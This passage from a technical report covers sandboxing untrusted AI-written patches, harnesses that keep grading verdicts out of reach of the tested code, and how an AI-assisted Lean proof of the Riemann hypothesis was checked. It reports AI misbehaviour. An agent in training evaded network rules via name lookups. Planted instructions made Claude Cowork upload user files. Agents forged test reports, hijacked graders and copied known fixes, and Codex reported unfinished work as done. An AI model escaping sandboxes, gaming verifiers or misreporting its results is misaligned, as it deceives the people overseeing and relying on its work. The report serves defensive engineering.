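| Memory and processes | 2 GB and 64 processes | A fault can't freeze the host |
| Afterwards | Destroy everything except the result | Nothing left behind can affect the next check |

The network line does the most to protect customer data. The firm can protect it further by testing with invented invoices, so that a leak would expose little of value.

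Code written for ordinary computers often breaks when it runs as an unprivileged user or on a read-only filesystem. METR's strict level omits a non-administrator account and a read-only system disk by default because most of METR's tasks are not built for them. At that level, an administrator inside the sandbox keeps only six of the usual powers. The firm has an easier job than METR because it owns the invoicing program and can change it to run as an unprivileged user.

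Sandlock limits memory by counting what a program requests through certain system calls, so it misses some kinds of memory growth that bypass those calls. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code but recommend control groups, which the kernel enforces, for code that tries to exhaust the machine. The firm can't tell in advance which kind of code it has, so it should use control groups.

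METR gives each attempt at a task a fresh container, disk and set of network rules, and destroys them afterwards. Its strict level does not start if it can't apply all of its controls. A silent fallback would be worse than an error, because the firm would think the patch had run without a network when it hadn't.

### Installing and compiling

The patch may run code through its build file before the tests start. Many package managers also let a package run a script during installation. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a framework discussed below, lists a malicious install script that sends out passwords as one of its main threats. If the firm installs the patch's dependencies on an ordinary developer's computer and sandboxes only the tests, any install script will run outside the sandbox.

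Opening a project folder in a programming tool can be enough to run untrusted code. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a fault in its coding agent, Claude Code, which read a project's settings at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Those settings could include a command to run automatically, so a stranger's project could run code before the user had agreed. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed the problems by not reading project settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

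Installation is awkward to confine because it usually needs the internet and the tests usually don't. Sandlock can withdraw network access when it sees the test program start. A cleaner solution is to use separate sandboxes, and download everything before the patch's code runs:

1. The firm reads the patch's list of packages as text and compares it with the program's existing list. A person has to approve any new package.
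2. A separate service downloads the exact versions as files and runs none of them. The service has network access, but no passwords, customer data or copy of the patch.
3. The service compares each file's hash with the firm's lock file, a list of approved versions and their hashes. A mismatch ends the check.
4. A build sandbox with no network receives the packages read-only, installs them and compiles the program.
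5. The firm copies out the compiled program as another untrusted artefact, destroys the build sandbox and starts a fresh one for the tests.

Step 2 is harder than it looks because some package managers run part of a package to find its dependencies. The service can avoid this by fetching files directly from the addresses in the lock file, or by accepting only prebuilt packages.

The lock file is one of the verifier commands, so it must come from the firm, not from the agent's folder. If an approved package were malicious, its install script would still run in step 4, but there would be no passwords for it to steal and no network connection for sending data out.

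### When a test needs a connection or a secret

Suppose the invoicing program looks up exchange rates from an outside service, which requires a password known as an API key. The firm should first try to test without a connection by recording the service's responses once and replaying them in the sandbox, which also makes the test repeatable. Replay can't show whether the patch still works with the live service, so the firm may also need a few tests that connect to it.

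A firm can limit a sandbox's network access with a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles all its connections and refuses any that the rules don't allow. Docker's *Network policies* describes one that handles web traffic and blocks other kinds of connection. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* sets tighter rules for its strict level. By default, its proxy accepts only exact site names and requests that normally fetch data rather than send it, and it won't connect to private addresses inside the organisation. An agent can therefore download code from GitHub but can't upload any.

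These rules make a leak harder but don't rule it out. The address of a request can carry data out, as with the links in the agent's PDF. A name lookup can too, because a program can hide data in the name it looks up. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups. The firm running the patch should therefore have the proxy look up names and give the patch no direct access to the lookup service.

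Permitting a site can also allow more than the firm intended. Anthropic let its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, contact Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them to work. An outside researcher showed that a file containing planted instructions and an attacker's API key could make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic now describes permitting a site as granting access to every function the site offers. It fixed the fault with a proxy that rejects any key except the one issued for that session.

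The API key needs its own protection, because any program that can read a key can copy it. A broker prevents this by keeping the key outside the sandbox. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the code a meaningless placeholder instead. When a request goes to the right site with the placeholder in the right field, a proxy on the host swaps in the real key. If the placeholder appears anywhere else in traffic the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also removes the real key from any reply that repeats it. Nous Research describes a similar design for its own agent in *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*.

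A broker stops the patch from copying the key, but not from using it. If the service accepts orders, the patch could still place a thousand of them. The firm should ask the provider for a test key that can only read exchange rates, and cancel it when the tests end.

### Testing the sandbox

A single wrong setting can remove a protection without producing any error. Fokou's Parallax, a design that separates an agent's reasoning from the program that carries out its actions, therefore tests the sandbox every time it starts. As Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, describes, the sandboxed process tries four things that should fail, before it contacts a language model or a user:

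- writing a file on the host;
- reading a known file on the host;
- connecting to an unauthorised address;
- reaching the trusted program that carries out actions.

If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. The firm can run the same check before it admits the patch. It can also add a test for each line of its permission list, such as a program that tries to use too much memory.

A probe can fail because the outside address is offline, even if the sandbox has full internet access. The firm should first run the same probe from an unrestricted machine to check that it can succeed.

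Probes can also raise false alarms. METR warns that gVisor shows programs imitations of some sensitive controls, including one that can restart the machine on a real Linux system. A program inside gVisor can write to this imitation without affecting the host. METR advises judging escape tests by whether the program reached the host, not by whether it could see a dangerous-looking control.

Fokou also reports that Parallax blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, but this figure measures a different component, which allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. Fokou gives no figure for how often the probes catch a faulty sandbox. The probes can find a wrong setting, but probably not an unknown flaw in the kernel.

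#### Scales for comparing sandboxes

Several organisations have tried to describe how strong a sandbox is. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools a model may use, its separation from the host and its access to the network. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, divides sandboxing into seven layers, which include the file system, the network and credentials. It scores each one from 0 to 4. For the patch's network access, the scores would work roughly like this:

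| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No control | The patch can connect to anything |
| 1 | The program can ignore the control | A setting asks the patch to use a proxy |
| 2 | Other software enforces it | The only route out is through a filtering proxy |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and the program can't undo it | A system-call filter refuses every connection |
| 4 | There is nothing to reach | The virtual machine has no network card |

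Separate scores show gaps that a single label would hide. The commercial sandbox E2B gets 4 for its Firecracker virtual machines but 1 for credentials, because programs inside the sandbox can read any secrets stored there. According to the taxonomy, the most common setup is a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable passwords, which it calls "a false sense of security".

The scores should be treated with caution. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of the software company Coder points out that nearly all of them come from product documentation rather than hands-on tests. The taxonomy also has no layer for what happens after containment fails. The same article applied the scale to the OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but most of the details the scale required were not public. It gave the network a 2 because the only permitted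 exit was a proxy with a flaw that the models exploited.

The taxonomy suggests combining products and taking the higher score in each layer. This seems too generous, because each product adds software that could fail. Anthropic reports that the established parts of its sandboxes, including gVisor and the virtual-machine software, have been dependable, and that the part that failed was a proxy it had written itself.

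### Deciding every exit outside the virtual machine

Tracekit Box, which Ghosh released in October 2026, runs each job in its own Firecracker virtual machine with no network card. The machine can exchange data with the host only through three numbered channels. One carries commands in and results out, another carries requests for outside connections, and the third supplies the start-up settings once and then closes.

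A program called the signer makes all the decisions on the host, where the virtual machine can't reach it. It allows or refuses each command that the host starts, each connection and each changed file, and signs a record of its decision. If the signer stops responding, nothing further runs or connects. Ghosh considers a monitor inside the virtual machine unreliable, because hostile code running beside it could stop it or feed it false information.

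When code in the machine asks for a site on the approved list, the host goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the site's numerical address and refuses private addresses, including those from which cloud providers hand out credentials.
2. It asks the signer for a decision.
3. It connects to the address that it checked.
4. For an encrypted connection, it checks that the site named in the opening message is the one the code requested.

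If a site isn't on the list, the signer decides first, and then a person on the host has two minutes to approve the connection. The host looks up the site's name only after approval, because the lookup itself would send the name to an outside server.

The firm's patch needs no connections, so the firm could leave the approved list empty. The only remaining channel would be the command channel, where the host treats every reply as untrusted, limits message size and rejects malformed messages.

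In Ghosh's tests on real hardware, all 13 checks passed in 28.5 seconds, including start-up. These included checks that the machine had no network card and that the proxy blocked a placeholder in the wrong field. Ghosh also used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs, and found nine faults, all since fixed. Six were in the proxy, the kind of component that failed at Anthropic. The most serious fault could have sent a real key to the wrong site while the signed record showed the right one.

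The signed record is evidence of which exits the job used, but not of whether its work was correct. It also does not list everything that happened inside the machine. If one approved command starts a hundred others, the record contains only the first command and whatever later passed through an exit.

Ghosh did not measure Tracekit Box's speed. Ghosh also did not have a capable agent try to escape from it, so the 13 checks cover only attacks that someone thought to script. The first version also runs Firecracker without its "jailer", which confines the monitor on the host. Code that broke through the monitor would therefore run under the same user account as the program that holds the real keys.

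## How is the verdict protected from the code being tested?

Running the patch in a virtual machine with no network and no passwords can protect the host, but the patch can still falsify its own result if the tests run alongside it. For example, it could write "all tests passed" where the firm looks for the verdict.

A stronger sandbox doesn't solve this, because the patch can tamper with its grade without escaping. Houlamy and colleagues point out that the known ways of doing this use only access that the harness grants. All of them would still work if a virtual machine replaced the container. The firm has to change what it puts in the sandbox beside the patch and which of the sandbox's outputs it trusts.

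### An audit of ten benchmarks

The best evidence on this problem comes from benchmarks for AI agents, whose harnesses are public and grade thousands of submissions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, collected reported cases of cheating and sorted their causes into eight classes of flaw. They then built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark in three stages:

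1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where an agent's work reaches the evaluator.
2. It checks the code against the eight classes and lists the flaws it finds.
3. It writes a program that tries to get the highest score without doing the tasks, and runs it to see whether it works.

The program has to start the benchmark in the official way. It may use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real evaluation.

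BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, ranging from 17 tasks to 5,030, and found 219 flaws. On nine of them, it reached near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The exception, AgentBench, combines very different kinds of task, and no single method worked on all of them. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make all the scores meaningless.

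These scores measure what a harness permits, not how often models cheat in practice, because BenchJack studied the grading code and was instructed to cheat. But some models do cheat in practice. Wang and colleagues cite a coding model whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history.

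SWE-bench also shows how a harness can run genuine tests and get a false result. Its harness applies the agent's patch in a container, restores the original test files and runs them. It does not remove other files that the patch added, so the patch can include a settings file that changes the outcomes the test software reports.

Five of the eight classes concern trust, isolation or permissions.

| Flaw | Design error | Repair |
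|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the evaluator share an environment, or even a process | Evaluate a copy of the work somewhere else |
| Answers shipped with the test | The reference solution is somewhere the agent can read it | Keep it out of every environment the agent or its code can reach |
| Code execution in the evaluator | The evaluator runs submitted text as part of its own program | Read the text as data in a fixed format |
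| Trusting untrusted output | The score comes from a log or file that the submission could have written | Work out the score again from the outputs |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't need | Grant permissions task by task |

The remaining classes are prompt injection of model judges, careless text matching, and gaps in the scoring logic. In one benchmark, a crash in the scoring program left no score, and later code did not count the missing score as a failure.

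Isolation failure, trust in untrusted output, or both were the main flaw in six of the ten benchmarks. A single method of exploiting either flaw works on every task. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, but they make other flaws worse. Part of AgentBench only had to compare answers to database questions, yet it ran with administrator privileges and could control the host's containers. Because another flaw let submitted text run as code, these permissions put the host at risk as well as the score.

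### Why patching the harness often fails

Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark. Nearly all the repairs stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack audited the repaired versions from scratch, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, were still highly vulnerable.

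The four that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Over three rounds of repair and renewed audit, the hackable share fell below 10% on all four. It fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, meaning that BenchJack found no way to hack them. The coding agent Claude Code did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the original designs. The benchmarks that stayed secure had better isolation, fixed scoring rules and structured outputs. In the others, the flaws were "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". If the firm finds that a patch has edited its tests, it could make the test files read-only, but the next patch could then replace the test software or the report. While the patch and the evaluator share a machine, the firm has to find each of these routes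 before an agent does.

### A sound harness for the invoicing patch

Moving the tests to a clean container helps, but it isn't enough if the verdict is still worked out there. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers did this and repeatedly strengthened the verifier. An attacker who had read the verifier still succeeded in 63% of attempts on a set of Terminal-Bench tasks. SplitBench, their grading system, therefore judges the results outside the environment that runs the tests. For the invoicing patch, the same design would work like this:

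1. **End the session.** The firm shuts down the agent's environment, so that no leftover process can change files during the check.
2. **Copy out the declared files.** The harness compares the agent's folder with the original program and takes only the changed files in the source folders, up to a fixed number and size. The agent's versions of the tests, its build cache and any tools it installed stay behind.
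3. **Start a clean environment.** The harness adds the changed files to a fresh copy of the firm's own system, builds the program once and saves the result. Each test starts from its own copy of that result.
4. **Add the private tests.** The sandbox receives invoices that the agent has never seen. The correct totals stay on the host.
5. **Run the code in a child process.** A small program called an adapter starts the invoicing program as a separate process, gives it an invoice and collects the answer.
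6. **Compare the outputs from outside.** The host accepts one short message in a fixed format, such as a single number, and compares it with the correct total.
7. **Write the verdict out of reach.** The host records the verdict in a file that no sandbox can open. A crash, a timeout or a malformed message counts as a fail. If the host's own software breaks down, there is no verdict.

The second step blocks an attack in which an agent replaced a download tool that Terminal-Bench later used to set up its tests. The tool is outside the declared folders, so the harness never copies it. The copying program reads files the agent controls, so SplitBench runs it without network access, prevents it from executing anything from the folder, and checks the list of files it returns.

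The third step stops one test from affecting another by running them in separate environments. A Terminal-Bench task asks for a single file that works as a program in both Python and C. The original tests run the Python version and then the compiled C version in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the C program before it runs.

Steps 4 to 6 make a false report useless. An ordinary test contains the statement "the total should be £880" and reports a pass or a fail, so code that controls the test can read the answer or change the report. In this design, the sandbox receives the invoice and returns a total, and the host decides whether the test passed by comparing that total with £880. A patch that has taken over the whole sandbox, including the adapter, can return any number, but it passes only if it returns £880.

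The protection depends on how hard the answer is to predict. If each of *n* independent tests has *m* equally likely answers, a patch that guesses passes them all with probability

P = (1/m)ⁿ

The chance of passing ten yes-or-no tests by guessing is one in 1,024, and a single total that must be correct to the penny can be much harder to guess. The firm can also pick some invoices at random for each run, so the agent can't prepare the answers.

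Some expected answers can be worked out from the task itself, so hiding them doesn't protect the verdict. In one task from Houlamy and colleagues, the agent had to make a software library reject web headers containing line breaks. A hostile agent left the library unchanged and wrote code that took over the adapter and reported a rejection whenever it found a line break. This was one of three faked implementations in 168 completed attempts by agents that could read the grading code. The firm would have the same problem with a test that checks whether a negative quantity causes an error. It can combine such tests with others that require the real calculation, and have someone read the changed code, where a takeover of the adapter would be visible.

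Running the patch in a child process, as in step 5, makes it harder for the patch to take over the adapter. If the adapter loads the patch into its own process, the patch can rewrite the adapter's functions in memory. Abkin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents*, needed reliable counts of completed tasks to calculate the energy used for each. They ran submitted functions in child processes that could not create files, start other processes or open ordinary network connections. Their verifiers did not rely on the code's own reports of success. They also retested an agent's work on new inputs wherever it could have memorised the answer to the visible example.

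A large program may have thousands of older regression tests, which check that existing features still work, and converting them all to this design would take a lot of effort. Houlamy and colleagues converted 112 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark. In 87 of them, they accepted the original test software's report for the regression tests and compared outputs only for the new feature. A patch can't pass such a task by forgery alone, because it must still produce the right outputs for the new feature. But a patch that corrected the tax and broke the currency conversion could pass by forging the report on the older tests. The firm should therefore start by converting the older tests that cover money.

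### Why some verifiers stay inside the tested environment

Harbor (2026), which makes a widely used format for agent tasks, added an option in May to verify work in a separate sandbox. Harbor says the benefits include a security boundary and being able to install the verifier's software in advance. However, the verifier can check only the files copied out of the original sandbox, not running programs, so each task has to save whatever the verifier needs to files.

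Houlamy and colleagues excluded 14 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks because they didn't fit the way SplitBench works. Three required leaving a program running, four set a speed target, and the rest needed special privileges or changes outside any folder that SplitBench could copy. A speed measured inside the sandbox is hard to trust because the submitted code controls the environment that takes the measurement.

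The verdict is harder still to protect in desktop work. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks for agents that operate 33 ordinary applications, such as browsers and office programs. Its verifiers run inside the tested desktop, because whether a task succeeded often depends on an application's settings, history or unsaved state. The verifiers query the applications directly through technical interfaces. *OpenComputer* reports that these checks agreed with human judgments more closely than a language model did, particularly when a screenshot didn't show the relevant detail. For an honest agent, a verifier inside the desktop may therefore give a more accurate verdict than one outside it. But the harness loads the verifier before the agent begins, so an agent with access to files or a terminal could in principle interfere with it.

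Designers who grade in a shared environment can still make tampering harder. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that compares coding agents with senior engineers, takes several precautions:

- It stops any processes that the agent left running.
- It copies the marking rubric into the container only after the agent's turn ends.
- It takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file the agent could modify.
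- It compares the grader program's hash with the released version, and flags suspicious changes such as altered system packages.

Each precaution blocks one particular way of tampering with the verdict, so they resemble the patches in the BenchJack study more than a redesign. A hash check shows that the grader program is intact, but the system it runs on could still give it false information.

Operating-system permissions offer an intermediate level of protection. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared four coding agents, running each as a low-privilege user who could not read the hidden tests. Every verdict came from records the agents could not change. This mattered because OpenAI's Codex reported finished work in 11 steps in which the hidden tests failed. However, the harness accidentally left API keys from four companies where every agent could read them.

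The firm can often avoid grading inside the tested environment. If the agent had set up the invoicing program as a running service, the firm could copy the program's files, start the service again in a clean sandbox, and send it invoices from outside as a customer would. Passing this test would show that the files are enough to produce a working installation, but not whether the agent's original installation works.

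### Testing the verifier before use

A harness can have faults of its own, so besides the unpatched program the firm should submit other work whose quality it already knows.

| Submission | Right verdict | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A patch known to be correct | Pass | The tests are too strict, or the environment is broken |
| A correct patch written in another way | Pass | The tests check the style of the solution |
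| The untouched program | Fail | The tests never exercise the fault |
| A program that answers £880 every time | Fail | The test invoices are too alike |
| A program that prints a success message and stops | Fail | The harness believes what the code reports |
| The correct patch with one necessary step removed | Fail | The tests leave a gap |

The first row is easy to neglect, but it matters because a verifier that rejected everything would still be right about all four bad submissions. The AI-written verifiers of Zhang and colleagues mostly err by rejecting correct submissions. They accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench tasks, counting a missing verdict as a rejection.

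Official benchmark verifiers more often make the opposite mistake. Zhang and colleagues tested τ²-bench, in which agents handle requests from simulated airline and bank customers. An agent that did nothing received full marks on 23 of 146 tasks, because the correct response left the database unchanged and the verifier checked only the database. On another 33 tasks, the verifier rejected inaction but caught only about half of the attempts that missed a step or got one value slightly wrong. The firm could make the same mistake by testing the patch only on invoices that the old program already calculated correctly.

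A constant answer also passed one of the AI-written verifiers in the study. The task was to write a program that uses sensor signals to find damage on a metal plate, and the starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The verifier, written by an ordinary coding agent, ran submissions only on signals from an undamaged plate and checked that the answer was somewhere on the plate, so the placeholder passed. A better verifier simulated damage at three known points, and the placeholder failed at the first.

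Abkin and colleagues required every verifier to pass tests like these before use. It had to accept the reference solutions and reject constant answers, unfinished templates and forged success messages. When the task was to repair a software library, it had to accept the original library and reject the copy with the planted defect. The researchers also tried to read hidden files and break out of the sandbox, and went ahead only when those attempts failed.

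Such tests can also be automated at scale. In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated 64,900 practice tasks for office and software agents. One AI agent wrote each verifier in its own sandbox, and another tested it on a valid solution and on incomplete, malformed and untouched work. Tasks that still failed after a limited number of repairs were discarded.

The set of trial submissions can be too weak to reveal any problems. To check theirs, Zhang and colleagues deleted one check at a time from a verifier and looked for a submission whose verdict changed. If no verdict changed, the set could not detect the missing check. They also ran each verifier three times on the same work and excluded two SWE-bench tasks whose verdicts differed between runs. In a benchmark that uses a language model as its judge, the verdict changed between two identical gradings on 72 of 500 tasks.

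Passing all these trials shows that a verifier can tell good from bad among the submissions someone thought to make. To find others it might misjudge, the firm can give another AI agent the grading code, without the correct totals, and ask it to get a bad patch accepted. Houlamy and colleagues ran such a trial after AI reviewers had found problems in 173 of the 180 converted tasks, including security problems in 67. The attacks exposed two more mistakes, one of which was a comment in a chess task's grading code that gave the expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues advise anyone who skips such a trial to have a person read each conversion before using it.

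## How was the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis checked?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as a library of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Alpöge considers the printed proof far too long for any human to check. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, confirmed that the proof is correct in their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this in a day because checking a proof in Lean doesn't require anyone to understand it.

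### A hard search and an easy check

Finding a proof can take far more work than checking one. Alpöge and Claude worked on the hypothesis for about six weeks, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, and the fastest program to check the result took just over three minutes. The verifier can therefore accept a proof from anyone, as with the factors of 8,051.

*Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) applied this idea to untrusted programs. The computer that will run a program defines a safety policy, and the supplier must provide a proof that the program obeys it. The computer checks the proof before running the program. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the program or on an outside authority. For the firm's invoice macro, the policy might be that the program reads only the invoice table and writes only the totals. The agent would do the hard work of proving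 this, and the firm would run a small checker.

Such a checker can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system in which users have to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, including the logic and the safety policy. One person could read that in a few days, which comes close to the completely examined monitor that Anderson's panel wanted in 1972.

A safety proof doesn't show that the totals are right, because a macro that writes zero in every row also satisfies the policy. To rule that out, the firm would need a proof that the tax calculation is correct, and someone would have to state exactly what a correct calculation is.

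### Lean and its kernel

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, like "number" or "text" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a value of that type. For example, the lemma that every multiple of 4 is even works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. If someone gives it a proof about a different number, the types don't match. The kernel, a relatively small part of Lean, checks that the types match throughout a proof.

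Few people write proofs in that much detail. Most use tactics, commands such as "simplify this" that run a program to fill in the steps. A faulty tactic does little harm, because the kernel checks the steps it produces. But tactics are general-purpose programs, authors can write their own, and Lean runs them while it compiles a file. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, they can perform arbitrary actions. Compiling a hostile library without protection can compromise the machine so thoroughly that no later check on that machine can be trusted.

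The manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones. It groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with the malicious ones, and describes four checks of increasing strength.

| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Blue ticks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this theorem | An unfinished proof in something the theorem relies on |
| List of axioms | Reveals unfinished proofs and extra assumptions | A theorem that hostile code inserted without the kernel seeing it |
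| Replay of the compiled files | The kernel checks every stored theorem again | Deliberately malformed files, or code that has already taken over the machine |
| Comparator | Compares the statement with a trusted copy and keeps hostile code away from the check | A fault shared by every kernel used, or a mistake in the trusted copy |

An axiom is a statement accepted without proof. Most mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, which allow mathematicians to treat equivalent statements as equal, choose an element from any non-empty collection, and treat related objects as one.

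Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why the list of axioms matters. The company displayed a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem with blue ticks beside it. The proof used native evaluation, in which Lean compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without checking it. If the compiled code and the kernel's definition give different answers, an author can use the contradiction to prove anything. Trail of Bits had found such a mismatch in a function that cuts up text. Recent versions of Lean record each answer obtained this way as an extra axiom, so the trick shows up in the list. The fault affected stable versions up to 4.33.1, the version in which Alpöge's library compiles, so anyone checking the library had to look at its axioms as well as the ticks.

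### How Comparator works

The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a nonprofit that develops Lean, built Comparator for competitions in which AI systems submit proofs. The verifier writes a Challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement and the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be. The producer supplies a Solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes the steps that follow:

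1. Comparator builds the Challenge in a sandbox based on the Linux feature Landlock.
2. A separate program, in its own sandbox, exports the compiled Challenge as plain data. The export lists definitions, statements and proof steps, and contains no tactics.
3. Comparator builds and exports the Solution in the same way. Any hostile code in the Solution runs here, where it can write to little besides the build folder.
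4. Outside the sandbox, Comparator compares the two statements, along with every definition they depend on. It also compares the basic definitions to which the kernel gives a special meaning.
5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
6. It feeds the exported Solution to the kernel, which checks every item from the beginning.

The fourth step stops a producer from redefining "prime" or the plus sign so that an easy theorem looks like a hard one. Comparing the visible text would miss this, because the text could be identical.

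Hostile code could tamper with the Solution's export while the sandbox is running, but the altered file would still have to contain a complete proof of the statement in the Challenge to be accepted. Dangerzone can't provide a similar guarantee for the pages it copies.

Comparator also avoids loading compiled Lean files outside the sandbox. Lean places such a file directly in memory and follows the addresses inside it, so a malformed file could compromise the program that loads it.

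The documentation lists six assumptions. One is simply that two helper programs are installed, and the others matter more.

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| The verifier controls or trusts the Challenge, everything it imports and the build settings | Comparator checks a proof of the wrong statement |
| Nobody has compiled the Solution, or any other hostile file, there before | Its code may already have changed the Challenge |
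| The sandbox works | Code in the Solution escapes during the build |
| Comparator runs without administrator powers | Escaping becomes easier and does more damage |
| The kernel is correct, or at least one is if Comparator uses two | A false proof passes |

The second assumption is easy to break by accident, because people naturally compile a new proof to see whether it works. The third already needs a workaround, a command in the documentation that guards against a known weakness in the sandbox until a later version of Linux fixes it. The sandbox also lets the build read the whole file system, so the machine should hold no passwords or private files.

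### The checks on the Riemann proof

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published a guide to judging AI-written proofs, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It poses four questions:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a fault in Lean?

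Even compiling a proof this large can be difficult. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox, in case it deleted files, and soon ran out of memory. The build succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A machine lent by the producer becomes part of the trusted computing base, so a build on it is somewhat weaker evidence than one on the verifier's own computer.

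Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same export file. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, published a log of the checks, with fingerprints of every file, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). All 175,187 modules (Lean source files) compiled without errors. The exported proof was 7.7 GB compressed and 61.6 GB unpacked, while the exported Challenge was about 0.35 GB unpacked. The main theorem used only the three standard axioms. The 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were identical, byte for byte, to the official copies, so nobody had altered the library the proof relies on.

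The log gave these results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release:

| Checker | Material | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export, 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
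| lean4lean, an independent checker written in Lean | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions supplied with Lean | Full export | Declined | No verdict |
| lean4lean, version supplied with Lean | None | Could not read the older core library | No verdict |
| Lean's kernel | Full export | Still running | No verdict yet |
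| Comparator | Challenge and Solution | Still running, after passing the statement and axiom checks in one run | No verdict yet |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not check the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. They had found no error, and they used a different exit code for unsupported proofs than for invalid ones. In the lean4lean run, five modules reached the default limit on calculation steps and passed when Sutherland raised it. The limit affects only how long the proof checker runs, and each step must still be valid. Raising a limit after a failure would be questionable for the invoicing patch, where speed may be part of the specification.

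In their statement of 21 November, the communities answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers from other developers had accepted the exported proof. The next day, Sutherland was still running the official kernel over the full export, according to ENTER.CO, although that kernel had already accepted each module separately. A computer with no network connection had also rebuilt the library and reproduced the export byte for byte.

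Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company whose model helped find the proof. This would be a serious weakness if the only evidence were the agent's report that everything had passed, but the log includes the files, fingerprints and commands, so other people could repeat the checks without relying on the agent or Sutherland.

### Bugs in the kernel

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. Two of them had failed together four months earlier.

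On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. It was invalid, but it had no visible gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement from which every other statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, wrote a postmortem, and skybrian reproduces much of it in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

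The bug concerned definitions that refer to themselves through another structure, such as a tree defined as a label together with a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts such a definition into a simpler one and checks the result. If the original had a parameter that nothing used, the conversion dropped it, and the kernel never checked what the author had put there. An author could put in something meaningless and derive a contradiction from it. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught this, so anyone exploiting the bug had to write a program that passed the definition directly to the kernel.

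nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug elsewhere. Kumar's proof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the place where Lean's kernel didn't look. nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had read the report of nanoda's bug.

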